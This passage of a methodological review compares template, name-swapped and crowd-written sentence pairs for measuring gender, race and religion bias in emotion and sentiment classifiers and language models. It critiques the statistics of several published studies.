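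No other country's names raised anger by nearly that much. Turkish names raised it by only 4.8% and Polish names lowered it, so the effect doesn't extend to all names from outside the English-speaking world. A few unusual names on the Moroccan list might account for much of the effect, but the country totals aren't detailed enough to tell. The sentiment model shows no similar effect. Moroccan names increased its negative labels by less than British names did, so the same names can affect two classifiers very differently.

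Negative sentiment rose and positive sentiment fell for every country, including the United Kingdom and the United States. Barriere and Cifuentes think this happened because the swap makes a tweet slightly unlike real tweets, so they treat the differences between countries as the meaningful result. By that standard, the gap in negative sentiment between British and Indian names is 2.5 percentage points, much less than the 7.9% in the table suggests.

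They also tested whether a classifier rates a tweet as more positive when the name in it is familiar to the classifier. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. They compared only versions of the same tweet, so differences between tweets didn't affect the result. Versions with lower perplexity tended to get a higher probability of positive sentiment. The correlation was -0.14 overall, and stronger for British and American names (about -0.18) than for Moroccan ones (-0.08).

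This supports the concern about rare names in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, but the link is weak. A correlation of -0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores. In the emotion model, the link reversed for Indian and Moroccan names, and the model predicted more optimism for the less familiar versions. Familiarity is probably one cause of the differences between names, but it can't be the main cause.

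### How many sentences survive

Most text doesn't name anyone. Quiroga, Bravo-Marquez and Barriere (2025), in *Adapting Bias Evaluation to Domain Contexts using Generative Models*, filtered two collections for usable sentences with named entities and discarded about 95% of each.

| Source | Texts searched | Usable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 8,851 | 475 | 5.4% |
| Wikipedia discussion comments | 20,000 | 1,101 | 5.5% |

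They used only 388 of the Wikipedia comments, to keep the two sources closer in size.

The low yield is less of a problem when unlabelled text is plentiful. The 475 tweets are more than three times as many as the 144 contexts in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, and with 50 names per country they give 23,750 test sentences for each country. The low yield is a serious problem when the tester has little text or needs a person to check every sentence.

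Checking is worthwhile because the software makes mistakes. Barriere and Cifuentes looked at 100 cases where it had marked a person's name in a tweet, and 88 were correct. At that rate, about 57 of the 475 tweets would have a personal name where the original didn't name a person. The software also misses some names, which lowers the yield.

Name swapping is also limited to groups that a name can suggest. Names can imperfectly indicate gender or nationality, but no names are typical of people who use wheelchairs. To test for disability bias, a tester would have to search for sentences that mention disability explicitly or pay people to write them.

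### How a swap can fail

A swap can make a sentence false or implausible. Suppose a tweet congratulates Serena Williams on winning Wimbledon, and the tester replaces her name with that of someone who never played tennis. The new tweet is false but still happy, so the pair is probably usable. A swap is a bigger problem when a reader needs to know who the person is to infer the emotion. In one CrowS-Pairs example, a man named either DeShawn or Hunter looks at members of the Ku Klux Klan as his horse rears. Nangia and colleagues point out that a man with a typically African American name has more reason to be alarmed. A higher fear score for DeShawn might therefore be correct.

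The simplest remedy is to discard such pairs. This loses little for gender. When Pikuliak and colleagues made gender-swapped versions of 254 items from StereoSet, another crowd-written set, they had to drop only four because the swap made no sense or the grammar was wrong. For race or religion, the loss is likely to be greater, because discarding pairs removes the sentences in which identity matters to the story. The remaining sentences are more like templates, in which the blank could be filled with anyone.

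Replacing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, even in English. One CrowS-Pairs worker turned "People from the Middle East" into "People from the Canada". In French, "bons élèves" (good pupils) becomes "bonnes élèves" when the pupils are female, so a tester can't change the gender without changing the adjective. Fort and colleagues found 75 French pairs that they could not reduce to a one-word difference for reasons like this. A tester can accept the extra changes, which keeps the sentence natural but means that more than one word could affect the system's output. Barriere and Cifuentes avoided most of the problem by replacing names only with names of the same gender, so their pairs can't compare men with women.

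After a tester replaces a name, other words in the sentence may still refer to the original person. In the invented tweet "So proud of Serena, she played her heart out #TeamSerena", replacing the first "Serena" with "Roger" leaves "she", "her" and the hashtag unchanged, so the tweet now refers to two people. Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced only one mention per comment, so some of their comments may have this fault. Testers can avoid it by changing every linked word or by keeping only sentences with a single mention. The first option takes manual work, and the second favours short, simple sentences over the long complaints and stories that make real-world text worth using.

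Some of the range that Prabhakaran and colleagues measured may reflect what people have written about the particular celebrities whose names they used. In their data, politicians and actors had stronger links to toxicity than musicians and athletes did. Common names avoid this problem, but many tweets that name someone are about public figures, and putting an unknown name in them can make them implausible, as when a tweet thanks "Emma Clarke" for a sold-out world tour. Barriere and Cifuentes suggest choosing names that fit the text, but then each country's names would appear in different tweets, which would weaken the comparison.

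Naming majority groups causes the same problem here as in the German templates. "The young gay man" is ordinary English, but Blodgett and colleagues note that writers seldom use "the young straight man". If the tester keeps "straight", the unusual wording may affect the score, but if the tester deletes it, only one sentence of the pair mentions sexual orientation.

A newer approach has a language model write the sentences. Quiroga and colleagues told language models to rewrite sentences from the Equity Evaluation Corpus in the style of 15 real tweets or Wikipedia comments. In their illustration, "Mary is angry" becomes "Mary is losing it fr", where "fr" is short for "for real". This method avoids the low yield because the source text doesn't have to name people. The tester can insert any name or noun afterwards.

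The rewritten sentences can be poor imitations of real tweets. The smallest of the three models used an average of 6.2 emojis per sentence, compared with 0.37 in real tweets. Another model, Mixtral, came close at 0.38 but used far fewer hashtags, links and mentions of other users. Rewriting can also change the meaning. The rewritten tweets averaged between 0.51 and 0.60 on a similarity measure where 1 means the same meaning. Quiroga and colleagues think these scores understate the similarity in meaning because the measure also reacts to changes in style, but they agree that people need to check the sentences. An emoji can express an emotion by itself, so a rewritten sentence may no longer have the emotion that its template guaranteed.

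## What happened when both kinds were run on the same emotion models?

The results so far come from different systems, so they can't show whether template pairs or crowd-written pairs reveal more bias. Kadan and colleagues ran both kinds on the same four emotion systems. The class-rate ratio fell below 0.80 only on crowd-written pairs, but for gender, the largest template set produced three times as many statistically significant score differences as the crowd-written pairs.

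### The systems and the pairs

Kadan and colleagues built the systems from versions of BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5 with 335 to 360 million parameters, and trained each on 8,566 labelled tweets from the 2018 competition. The systems have no neutral class, so each has to label every sentence as anger, fear, joy or sadness, even one that expresses no emotion. The article doesn't report how accurately the systems classify tweets, which makes it harder to tell bias from general unreliability.

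The table shows how many pairs came from each set.

| Comparison | Equity Evaluation Corpus | BITS | Edited CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1,400 | 120 | 263 |
| European and African Americans | 2,800 | 72 | 566 |

The article gives the number of race pairs in the Equity Evaluation Corpus as 2,800 where it describes the sets, but as 1,400 in the discussion. The higher number is almost certainly right, because 2,800 race pairs and 1,400 gender pairs make exactly the 8,400 sentences that Kadan and colleagues selected. They also used BITS to compare men and women with non-binary people, and CrowS-Pairs to compare Christians, Muslims and Jews, with 104 sentences per group.

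The researchers checked the CrowS-Pairs sentences by hand and edited pairs whose sentences differed in more than the group named. One original pair contrasted "African American people are not very ambitious as a whole" with "European American people are very ambitious as a whole". They turned it into two pairs, one with "not" in both sentences and one without it. Splits like this probably explain why the edited set has 566 race pairs while the original had 516. For a version without "not", one system predicted joy when the sentence was about white people and anger when it was about Black people.

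The main measures were the class-rate ratio, the mean absolute score difference and a paired t-test. The published formula uses the score of the highest-scoring emotion for each sentence, so if a model labels one sentence in a pair joy at 0.70 and the other fear at 0.70, the score difference is 0. The score measures can therefore miss a change of class.

### Only crowd-written pairs gave ratios below 0.80

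These are the class-rate ratios for BERT when it compared European Americans with African Americans:

| Emotion | Equity Evaluation Corpus | BITS | Crowd-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.996 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Fear | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.743 |
| Joy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.797 |
| Sadness | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.724 |

BERT failed the 0.80 threshold for three of the four emotions on the crowd-written pairs, but for none on either template set. Across all systems and groups, 26 of the 80 ratios from crowd-written pairs were below 0.80, compared with none of the 96 from template pairs, where the lowest was 0.866.

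Only five of those 26 ratios concern gender or race. Three are BERT's ratios in the table, and the other two are T5's ratios between men and women for anger (0.765) and fear (0.778). The remaining 21 concern religion, which neither template set was used to test.

BITS was unlikely to produce a low ratio for race because it has only 72 pairs, or about 18 per emotion. BERT's ratios of 0.948 and 0.950 are about what would result if a single pair changed from anger to sadness (18/19 and 19/20). For a ratio to fall below 0.80, about four sentences would have to leave the same class. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has roughly 350 gender pairs and 700 race pairs per emotion, enough to produce almost any ratio, but all its ratios were between 0.933 and 1.

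### Two sentences can decide a ratio

A ratio can also fall below the threshold by chance when the counts are small. Suppose a system predicts joy for both sentences in 6 pairs and for only one sentence in each of 2 other pairs. If the joy sentences in those 2 pairs are about the same group, the counts are 8 and 6, the ratio is 0.75 and the system counts as biased. If they are about different groups, the counts are 7 and 7 and the ratio is 1. When the direction of each change is random, both outcomes are equally likely, so a system with no systematic bias fails half the time. With ten times as many pairs of each type (60 and 20), it would fail about once in 2,500 tests.

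Some of the religion results probably rest on counts this small. The article gives the ratios but not the counts. T5's ratios for joy were 0.624 for Christians and Muslims, 0.375 for Christians and Jews, and 0.600 for Muslims and Jews. The smallest counts that fit these ratios are 8 sentences about Christians, 5 about Muslims and 3 about Jews, out of 104 each.

GPT-2's joy ratios for the same three comparisons were 0.545, 0.600 and 0.909. The smallest counts of joy predictions that fit these ratios are 6 for Christians, 11 for Muslims and 10 for Jews. If these counts are right, GPT-2 predicted joy least often for Christians, while T5 predicted it most often for them. The ratios don't show which group had the higher rate, because the lower rate is always the numerator.

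T5's ratio of 0.375 is the lowest in the study, but the mean absolute score difference for the same comparison is 0.001, the smallest of any crowd-written comparison. If the counts were 8 and 3, at least five pairs changed class. Such a small difference would then be hard to explain unless the score figures exclude pairs whose class changed. In that case, the 0.001 would be based on at most three pairs.

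Kadan and colleagues conclude that the systems are more biased about religion than about gender or race. Only the crowd-written pairs cover all three, and their results depend on the measure. The ratios support the conclusion, with 21 of 48 below 0.80 for religion and 3 of 16 for race. But the mean absolute score difference averaged nearly the same for religion (0.087) as for race (0.081). At the 0.05 level, 17 of 48 score differences were significant for religion (35%) and 11 of 16 for race (69%), although the religion comparisons had fewer pairs.

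### Significance tests rank the sets differently

The next table summarises the results for gender and race. Each row covers 16 results, one for each combination of four systems and four emotions. The third column gives the average of the 16 mean absolute score differences.

| Set and comparison | Ratios below 0.80 | Mean absolute score difference | p below 0.05 | p below 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
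| Equity Evaluation Corpus, gender | 0 | 0.016 | 12 | 7 |
| BITS, gender | 0 | 0.012 | 6 | 0 |
| Crowd-written, gender | 2 | 0.067 | 4 | 0 |
| Equity Evaluation Corpus, race | 0 | 0.039 | 9 | 3 |
| BITS, race | 0 | 0.016 | 4 | 0 |
| Crowd-written, race | 3 | 0.081 | 11 | 6 |

The gender rows compare only men and women. The last column uses a stricter threshold of about 0.0003, which is 0.05 divided by the study's 176 t-tests. Kiritchenko and Mohammad corrected for the number of tests in the same way, but Kadan and colleagues did not.

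When the group in a sentence was changed, the mean absolute difference in scores was larger for the crowd-written pairs than for either template set. This was true for all four systems and all four emotions, for both gender and race.

The significance tests support this for race but not for gender. The Equity Evaluation Corpus gave 12 significant gender results, while the crowd-written pairs gave only 4. BITS gave more than the crowd-written set, although it has less than half as many pairs. Under the stricter threshold, only the Equity Evaluation Corpus gave significant gender results.

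For example, changing the gender in the template pairs moved GPT-2's sadness score by an average of only 0.011, but most of the changes gave the man the higher score (p = 4.5 × 10⁻²⁹). On the crowd-written pairs, the average change was 0.047, more than four times as large, but the changes went both ways and largely cancelled out (p = 0.313).

Sample size also affects the comparison, since the Equity Evaluation Corpus has more than five times as many gender pairs as the crowd-written set. The crowd-written set gave a larger number of significant race differences than the Equity Evaluation Corpus under both thresholds, even though it had only about a fifth as many pairs.

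### Where the sets agree

For 4 of the 32 combinations of system, emotion and comparison, all three sets gave a significant difference at the 0.05 level, and each time the direction was the same:

- BERT gave higher anger scores to sentences about women.
- BERT gave higher sadness scores to sentences about men.
- GPT-2 gave higher anger scores to sentences about African Americans.
- T5 gave higher fear scores to sentences about European Americans.

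These are the study's best-supported individual findings, because they don't depend on the choice of sentences.

Testers who use only templates can miss racial differences in joy scores. On the crowd-written pairs, all four systems gave significantly higher joy scores to sentences about European Americans, by very roughly 7% to 11%. On the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the gap was in the same direction but only 0.3% to 1.4%, and it was significant for only two systems. On BITS, it was not significant for any system. Most systems in the 2018 competition also gave higher joy scores to sentences with European American names, so the crowd-written pairs seem to magnify a known pattern.

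These percentages and directions come from a measure that Kadan and colleagues call the average confidence score. For each pair, it divides the first group's score by the second group's and subtracts the result from 1. The average over all pairs should be negative when the first group scores higher.

The formula is flawed because it is skewed towards the first group, which is men in the gender comparison and European Americans in the race comparison. If the two groups score 0.5 and 0.9 in one pair, and 0.9 and 0.5 in another, they are level overall, but the pairs contribute 0.44 and -0.80, which average to -0.18. The skew grows as the scores become more scattered, so it is worst on crowd-written pairs.

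T5's results on the crowd-written gender pairs are a likely example. The measure is negative for all four emotions, which suggests higher scores for men, but the smallest p-value is 0.385. The joy result for race is safer because the t-test, which uses plain differences, found a significant gap for every system, though the exact size of the gap is less certain.

### Why the sets might differ

Kadan and colleagues think BITS misses most bias because it is small and its sentences contain explicit emotion words. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has the same kind of wording, but they think its larger size partly makes up for this. (The article calls the corpus's emotion terms "implicit", apparently by mistake.) They believe CrowS-Pairs reveals more bias because its sentences are closer to real language.

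Dataset size explains part of the significance results. The two template sets are similar in style, and the larger one gave at least twice as many significant differences for both gender and race. But size can't explain the ratios, because the Equity Evaluation Corpus is by far the largest set and never gave a ratio below 0.80. Something about the crowd-written sentences themselves must affect the ratios.

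Realism is a much better explanation for the race results than for the gender results. If realistic sentences were generally better at exposing bias, the crowd-written gender pairs should have given more than 4 significant results out of 16. One possible reason they didn't is that different gender stereotypes, such as being emotional and being violent, move the scores in opposite directions and leave the average near zero. The published totals don't separate the pairs by stereotype, so they can't confirm this.

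The comparison also can't isolate realism, because the sets differ in too many other ways:

- **Length.** One of Nangia and colleagues' example sentences has 23 words, while no sentence in the Equity Evaluation Corpus has more than ten.
- **Emotion wording.** Every template sentence in the Equity Evaluation Corpus test contains an explicit emotion word. Many crowd-written sentences contain none, which may leave more room for the group to affect the prediction.
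- **Identity terms.** The race pairs in the Equity Evaluation Corpus use first names such as "Latisha" and "Katie". The crowd-written pairs often name the group outright, as in "African American people".
- **Topic.** Contributors wrote the crowd-written sentences about stereotypes. If a system has learned a stereotype, these are the sentences most likely to trigger it, and ordinary text may do so much less often.

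The topic of the sentences is probably the most serious problem for the claim about realism. A person wrote "African American people are very ambitious as a whole", and it has no emotion word, but it is a general statement about a race, and few customer reviews or tweets make such statements. A test with crowd-written sentences about everyday events could show whether human authorship matters when the sentences contain no stereotype.

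Kadan and colleagues dropped the 240 sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus that have no emotion word, such as "I saw my aunt in the market", though these could have served as a check. Pairing them like the rest would have given 40 gender pairs and 80 race pairs, which is more race pairs than BITS has. If the class had often changed within these pairs, the missing emotion word would have been a likely cause, since the sentences are short, simple and free of stereotypes. If it had rarely changed, the stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs would have looked more important.

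Kadan and colleagues accept part of this, writing that some findings of little or no bias may reflect the limits of the test sets and measures rather than the systems. Findings of bias may also reflect those limits.

### Did the bias come from the training text?

Before testing the systems, Kadan and colleagues looked for a source of bias in the text used to build them. They counted how often any of 735 emotion words appeared in the same sentence as any of about 1,000 terms for social groups. They searched in the training tweets, in Wikipedia, in a collection of books and in samples of two web collections.

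The racial groups differed much more in the tweets than in the other sources. In the tweets, 52% of the emotion words that appeared with terms for African Americans were anger words, compared with 23% for European Americans. For joy words, the figures were 13% and 34%. In Wikipedia, the two groups differed by less than one percentage point for every emotion.

The tweet percentages probably rest on very few examples. The smallest counts that could produce them are 46 matches for African Americans and 102 for European Americans, in a collection of about 10,000 tweets.

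Kadan and colleagues see hints that these imbalances carry over into the predictions. Joy fits this pattern, since the tweets and the crowd-written results both link it more with European Americans. Anger fits poorly, because BERT showed no significant race difference in anger on any of the three sets, and XLNet gave slightly higher anger scores to European American names in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. All four systems were trained on the same tweets, so if the tweets were the main cause, the results should agree on anger, where the tweets are most lopsided. Each model's earlier training text, or chance in the training on tweets, may matter more.

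### Newer models

BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5 date from 2018 to 2020, and few developers would now choose them for a new emotion system. No one seems to have published a repeat of the three-set comparison on current language models, though three newer studies come close in different ways.

*No LLM is Free From Bias* tested the same four models on the Equity Evaluation Corpus and CrowS-Pairs, but with different tasks. The models scored emotional intensity on the template sentences, while on CrowS-Pairs they chose which of two group words should fill a blank. For race, the study ranked Phi-3.5 as the least biased model on the template sentences, followed by Mistral and Llama 3.1. On CrowS-Pairs, the order of these three was reversed. Choosing a model based on one test is therefore risky, but the results don't show that the sentences caused the reversal, because the task changed too.

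Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, took 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, swapped the gender in each, and asked six models which of 26 emotions the person probably felt. Only 4 of the 155 comparisons between men and women were significant at the 0.05 level, fewer than the 8 or so expected by chance, and none of the 4 were for GPT-5-mini.

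This is some evidence that overall gender differences are small in newer models. However, the test compares only the total number of times each emotion appears for men and for women, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Software generated the descriptions, so the study can't show whether human-written sentences would give a different result.

The newest evidence on race comes from a different kind of test. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) told four recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to pretend to be a person of a given age, race and gender and choose how that person would feel about real news headlines. In 82 of the 84 statistically significant differences between Black and white personas, the models chose more negative emotions for the Black persona. The pattern also held for headlines unrelated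 to race.

This result shows that recent models still link race with emotion, and that a test can reveal this link with sentences that don't mention the group. It doesn't measure how the models would label a sentence about a Black or white person, because the race was in the instructions rather than in the headline.

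## Do explicit emotion words hide bias?

In Kadan and colleagues' systems, swapping the gender changed the scores about four times as much on the crowd-written pairs as on the larger set of template pairs. This may be because every template sentence contained an explicit emotion word. A system can predict anger from the word "furious" alone, so changing "my son" to "my daughter" would have little effect on the score.

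### How a strong cue shrinks a score difference

An emotion classifier of this kind works in two steps. It adds up the evidence for each emotion, which can be any number, and then turns the evidence into a probability. For a single emotion, the second step is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

where z is the evidence for that emotion relative to the others and p is the score. The curve is steepest at p = 0.5, where the evidence is evenly balanced, and flattens out near 0 and 1.

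Suppose a system has learned to link men with anger, so that a male term adds a small amount d to the evidence for anger. The effect on the score is roughly

change in score ≈ p(1 - p)d

The factor p(1 - p) is 0.25 when the score is 0.5 but only 0.007 when the score is 0.993. The table shows the exact effect of d = 0.5 at four starting points.

| Evidence for anger | Score | Score after adding 0.5 | Change |
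|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.087 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.122 |

The top row could be a sentence like "My son feels furious", and the bottom row an ambiguous one like "My son asked to speak to the manager again." The learned association is the same in both, but it moves the score more than 40 times as far in the ambiguous sentence, where it can also change the predicted emotion. If the system gives the "daughter" version 0.47 for anger and 0.53 for sadness, changing "daughter" to "son" raises anger to 0.59 and makes it the prediction. In the "furious" sentence, a log-odds shift of 0.5 in either direction changes nothing a user would notice.

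Kadan and colleagues' pair about becoming a doctor shows how much this could matter. Its joy scores of 0.700 and 0.506 differ by 0.82 in log-odds. The same difference would lower a score of 0.993 only to 0.985. The logistic curve alone could also explain the fourfold gap between the two kinds of gender pair if typical scores were about 0.95 on the templates and 0.75 on the crowd-written sentences.

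This assumes that the identity term adds the same amount of evidence in every sentence. Language models combine words in more complicated ways, so "my son" might add a lot next to "manager" and nothing next to "furious". A tester can check this by converting each score p to evidence, z = ln(p / (1 - p)), before subtracting. If the differences in evidence are similar for both kinds of sentence but the differences in score are not, the flat part of the curve is hiding the association.

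Whether explicit emotion words hide bias also depends on the text the system will read. If a company's customers nearly always write sentences like "I am furious", the tiny difference on the templates is a good estimate of the bias they will encounter, but it is a poor estimate for customers who just describe what went wrong.

### Templates with no emotion word

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also ran their gender analysis on just the four neutral templates, such as "[person] has two children". The next table compares the results with those for the full corpus, averaged over all submissions to the 2018 competition. As before, it gives separate averages for pairs where the female sentence scored higher and pairs where the male sentence did.

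| Task | Female higher, full corpus | Female higher, no emotion word | Male higher, full corpus | Male higher, no emotion word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Fear | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Joy | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Sadness | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Valence | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that gender words can have a bigger impact on neutral sentences than on sentences with emotion words. The table supports this only weakly. Valence differences rose by about a quarter, but most of the other differences hardly changed.

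The increase looks larger among submissions with a statistically significant difference. For those that scored women higher on valence, the average rose from 0.023 on the full corpus (22 submissions) to 0.039 on the neutral sentences (5 submissions). The neutral sentences give 44 comparisons instead of 1,584, so mostly submissions with large or very consistent differences could still reach significance, which raises the group's average.

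The small number of comparisons also explains much of the fall in significant results, from 167 of the 219 submissions to 29. Using 1/36 as many comparisons shrinks the test statistic to about a sixth of its size, even if the differences stay the same. For race, the four templates would give only four comparisons.

The few significant results lean the same way as before. All 13 on joy and valence gave women higher scores, and 6 of the 8 on fear gave men higher scores. In the full corpus, it was unclear whether men scored higher on fear for being afraid or for being frightening. A sentence like "I saw my brother in the market" describes him as neither, so these systems seem to link fear with men themselves, though six submissions is a small number.

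This is not a good test of the mechanism, for two reasons. First, the 2018 systems predicted intensity directly, so the probability curve need not apply to them. Second, a neutral sentence can be easy to classify. A system can give "My aunt has two children" a probability of anger near zero, where the curve would also be flat. On valence, a neutral sentence belongs in the middle of the scale. The differences grew most on that task, which fits the mechanism, but it is only one task out of five. A better test would use sentences that express an emotion without naming it.

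### Texts with the emotion cues removed

Sosea and Caragea (2025), in *Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models*, produced texts of this kind by rewriting existing ones. They started from GoEmotions, Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, and CancerEmo, posts from a health forum labelled with eight. They trained a BERT model on each dataset and took the test examples it classified correctly, 1,745 from GoEmotions and 1,603 from CancerEmo.

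Five students then rewrote these texts to express the same emotion less explicitly without changing the meaning. After each attempt, they saw BERT's new prediction and its confidence in the right answer. They stopped when BERT predicted the wrong emotion, or after four attempts. In one comment, replacing "thank you" with "shout out to you" cut BERT's confidence in gratitude from 0.99 to 0.21. By the formula above, the same association between a group and gratitude would move the score about 17 times as far after that change.

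The table gives F1 scores on the original texts and after up to four rewrites. Sosea and Caragea trained OPT-IML, an open language model, on the original examples and gave ChatGPT only instructions.

| Model | GoEmotions, original | GoEmotions, rewritten | CancerEmo, original | CancerEmo, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
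| OPT-IML | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

BERT scored near zero largely because the students kept rewriting the texts until BERT failed. The rewritten sets also include the texts that BERT had misclassified from the start, which are probably hard for other models too. ChatGPT's fall from 0.63 to 0.17 is more informative, since nobody chose the rewrites to defeat ChatGPT. Rewording alone does not explain this fall, because ChatGPT's score on GoEmotions dropped only to 0.59 when Sosea and Caragea translated the texts into German and back, which kept most of the emotion words.

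Missing cues explain only part of the loss, because some rewrites contain words that point to the wrong emotion. Sosea and Caragea give the example of a sarcastic comment that uses "amazing" and "love" about a last-minute rule change. By the fourth rewrite, texts with such misleading words were almost as common as texts with an explicit emotion word.

Newer models may depend less on emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) describes 96 short stories that convey emotions only through situations and behaviour. A follow-up, *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), reports that small classifiers reading the internal activity of six language models could separate these stories perfectly from matched neutral ones. However, detecting emotion is easier than naming it. A model could detect that a story is emotional without clearly distinguishing anger from sadness, and a person's gender could then affect its answer.

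Sosea and Caragea did not swap any identity terms, so their results measure how much models rely on emotion cues, not how biased the models are. Without these cues, a model may start to use the person's group, or it may make more random errors.

Rewriting a sentence without its emotion word, then swapping the name in both versions, would tell these apart. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), a benchmark that bans about 70 emotion-bearing words and phrases, would replace "Maya felt nervous as she waited for her exam result" with "Maya kept refreshing the portal every few seconds while the result loaded." Putting a man's name in both versions gives four sentences about the same event. If the name changes the score more in the second version, the word "nervous" was masking an effect. This test would mostly remove the differences in length, topic and authorship that complicate the comparison between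 templates and crowd-written sentences.

### Swapping gender in image captions

If explicit emotion words hide bias, models should show more of it on descriptions that leave the emotion to be inferred. The photograph descriptions that Herbert and colleagues used are of this kind, stating who is in the picture, what the person is doing, where and how. Yet only four differences between men and women were significant, fewer than expected by chance.

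The four significant differences were in doubt/confusion for GPT-4o mini, pleasure for Mistral, and anticipation and sensitivity for LLaMA. None would remain significant after a correction for multiple tests like the one Kiritchenko and Mohammad used. No model showed a significant difference for anger or sadness. Herbert and colleagues conclude that these three models are each biased on at least one emotion. But with 26 emotions to test, an unbiased model has about a 74% chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent.

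The lack of significant results is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because the statistical test treats the male and female versions of a caption as unrelated, although they are nearly identical and should usually get similar labels. A paired test would remove the variation they share and could pick up smaller differences. Still, taking away the emotion words can only magnify an association that exists, so it won't reveal much if these models link gender and emotion weakly.

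Herbert and colleagues also tried to remove gender bias from Mistral, which started with one significant difference. It still had one when they told it to disregard any gender bias, and when they asked it to reason step by step. When they showed it an example in which a man and a woman in the same situation got the same labels, the number rose to five. Two of these were for happiness and sensitivity, which are both among the labels in the example.

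Only further training on male and female versions of 100 captions, paired with the same emotion labels, brought the number to zero. In the workshop version of the study, published in February 2026, Herbert and colleagues report that the retrained models gave each caption about 21 of the 26 possible labels and never predicted anger. A model that assigns nearly every emotion to everyone will treat men and women alike, but it is useless for recognizing emotions.

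Another version of the study used different training settings and avoided this problem. The retrained model gave about six labels per caption and still showed no significant differences. This is better evidence that the training worked, but the training had only one difference to remove, which may have been due to chance. Herbert and colleagues did not check the predictions against the correct labels, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

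### Events with an assigned gender

A test on people's accounts of their own lives gave a very different result. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) used 7,586 events from ISEAR, a survey that asked about 3,000 people in 37 countries to describe situations in which they felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness and shame. The researchers told the language models GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 to take on the identity of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel in each situation.

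The next table shows how often the models gave five of the emotions. The last column is the smaller count divided by the larger, which is close to the class-rate ratio because both genders had the same number of prompts.

| Emotion | As a man | As a woman | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 | 0.53 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 | 0.65 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 | 0.68 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 | 0.43 |
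| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 | 0.84 |

Four of the five fall below the usual 0.80 threshold. When a model answered "anger" while answering as a man, it gave the same answer as a woman only 53% of the time. Many of the other answers changed to sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal. The largest Llama 2 model gave anger about five times as often for men as for women, while Mistral and GPT-4 had the smallest gaps overall.

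The results probably differ from those of the caption study for several reasons. The models are mostly older, and the prompts invite stereotypes. One prompt tells the model that it is critical to stay true to the characteristics of its role, but the only characteristic specified is gender. Herbert and colleagues asked about another person's feelings and did not draw attention to gender.

Pikuliak (2025), in *GenderBench*, tested 12 newer models in both ways. One test, *Isear*, asks a model to imagine being a man, a woman or a non-binary person in the ISEAR situations. A second test gives the model a Reddit post, states the writer's gender and asks whether the writer is stressed. In *GenderBench 1.0 Results*, Pikuliak (2025) reports that the largest gap between any two genders was 2.1 to 7.8 percentage points on the first test and 0.2 to 1.7 on the second. The two ranges aren't fully comparable,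 because the first takes the widest gap over a list of emotions, but they suggest that models use gender more when they play a role than when they read someone else's text.

Pikuliak rates all 12 models as healthy on these tests. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues call the anger gap in the 2024 study strong evidence of stereotyping, although it was only about 6 percentage points when pooled over the five models (roughly 12% against 7%). The verdicts differ partly because a 6-point gap looks small as a difference but large as a ratio. Pikuliak also suspects that researchers in this field mostly publish tests that find bias, and deliberately includes tests on which models do well.

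### Is using gender always an error?

Herbert and colleagues treat equal predictions for men and women as the unbiased baseline, but accept that this can be questioned. If men and women really express emotions differently, a model that uses gender when the text is unclear may be making a justified estimate. The researchers have no data to confirm or rule this out.

The mechanism described above can't settle the question, because good statistical reasoning would follow the same curve. Suppose that after an argument, the odds of anger rather than some other emotion are 1.65 times as high for men. A perfect guesser would add 0.5 to the evidence for anger on learning that the person is a man. That addition would matter a lot for an ambiguous text and hardly at all for a text containing "furious", just as it would if it came from a stereotype.

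Making a system choose a single emotion also exaggerates real differences. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women feel angry in some situation, and the rest feel sad. A system that always picks the likelier emotion for each gender will label every man angry and every woman sad. It will be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignored gender, but it will mislabel every angry woman.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues reply that the models' gender differences are far larger than any real ones. They checked the middle-sized Llama 2 against the emotions that people had reported for their own events. It recognised 93% of the anger events when it answered as a man and 49% when it answered as a woman, an equal-opportunity gap of 0.44. The published precision and recall imply that it predicted anger about 1.8 times as often as it should have for men and 0.6 times as often as it should have for women.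 It also predicted sadness for women about twice as often as it should have. When given the case of a woman who had reported anger after a serious argument with someone dear to her, the smallest Llama 2 answered sadness as a woman and anger as a man.

The check is less decisive than it appears, because the survey asked everyone for one situation per emotion, so anger makes up about a seventh of the events for both men and women. If men are angry more often in daily life, the survey would not show it, and a model that had learned the true rates would look biased here. Even so, the largest Llama 2 gave anger five times as often for men as for women on the same events, and the true rates would have to differ enormously to justify that gap.

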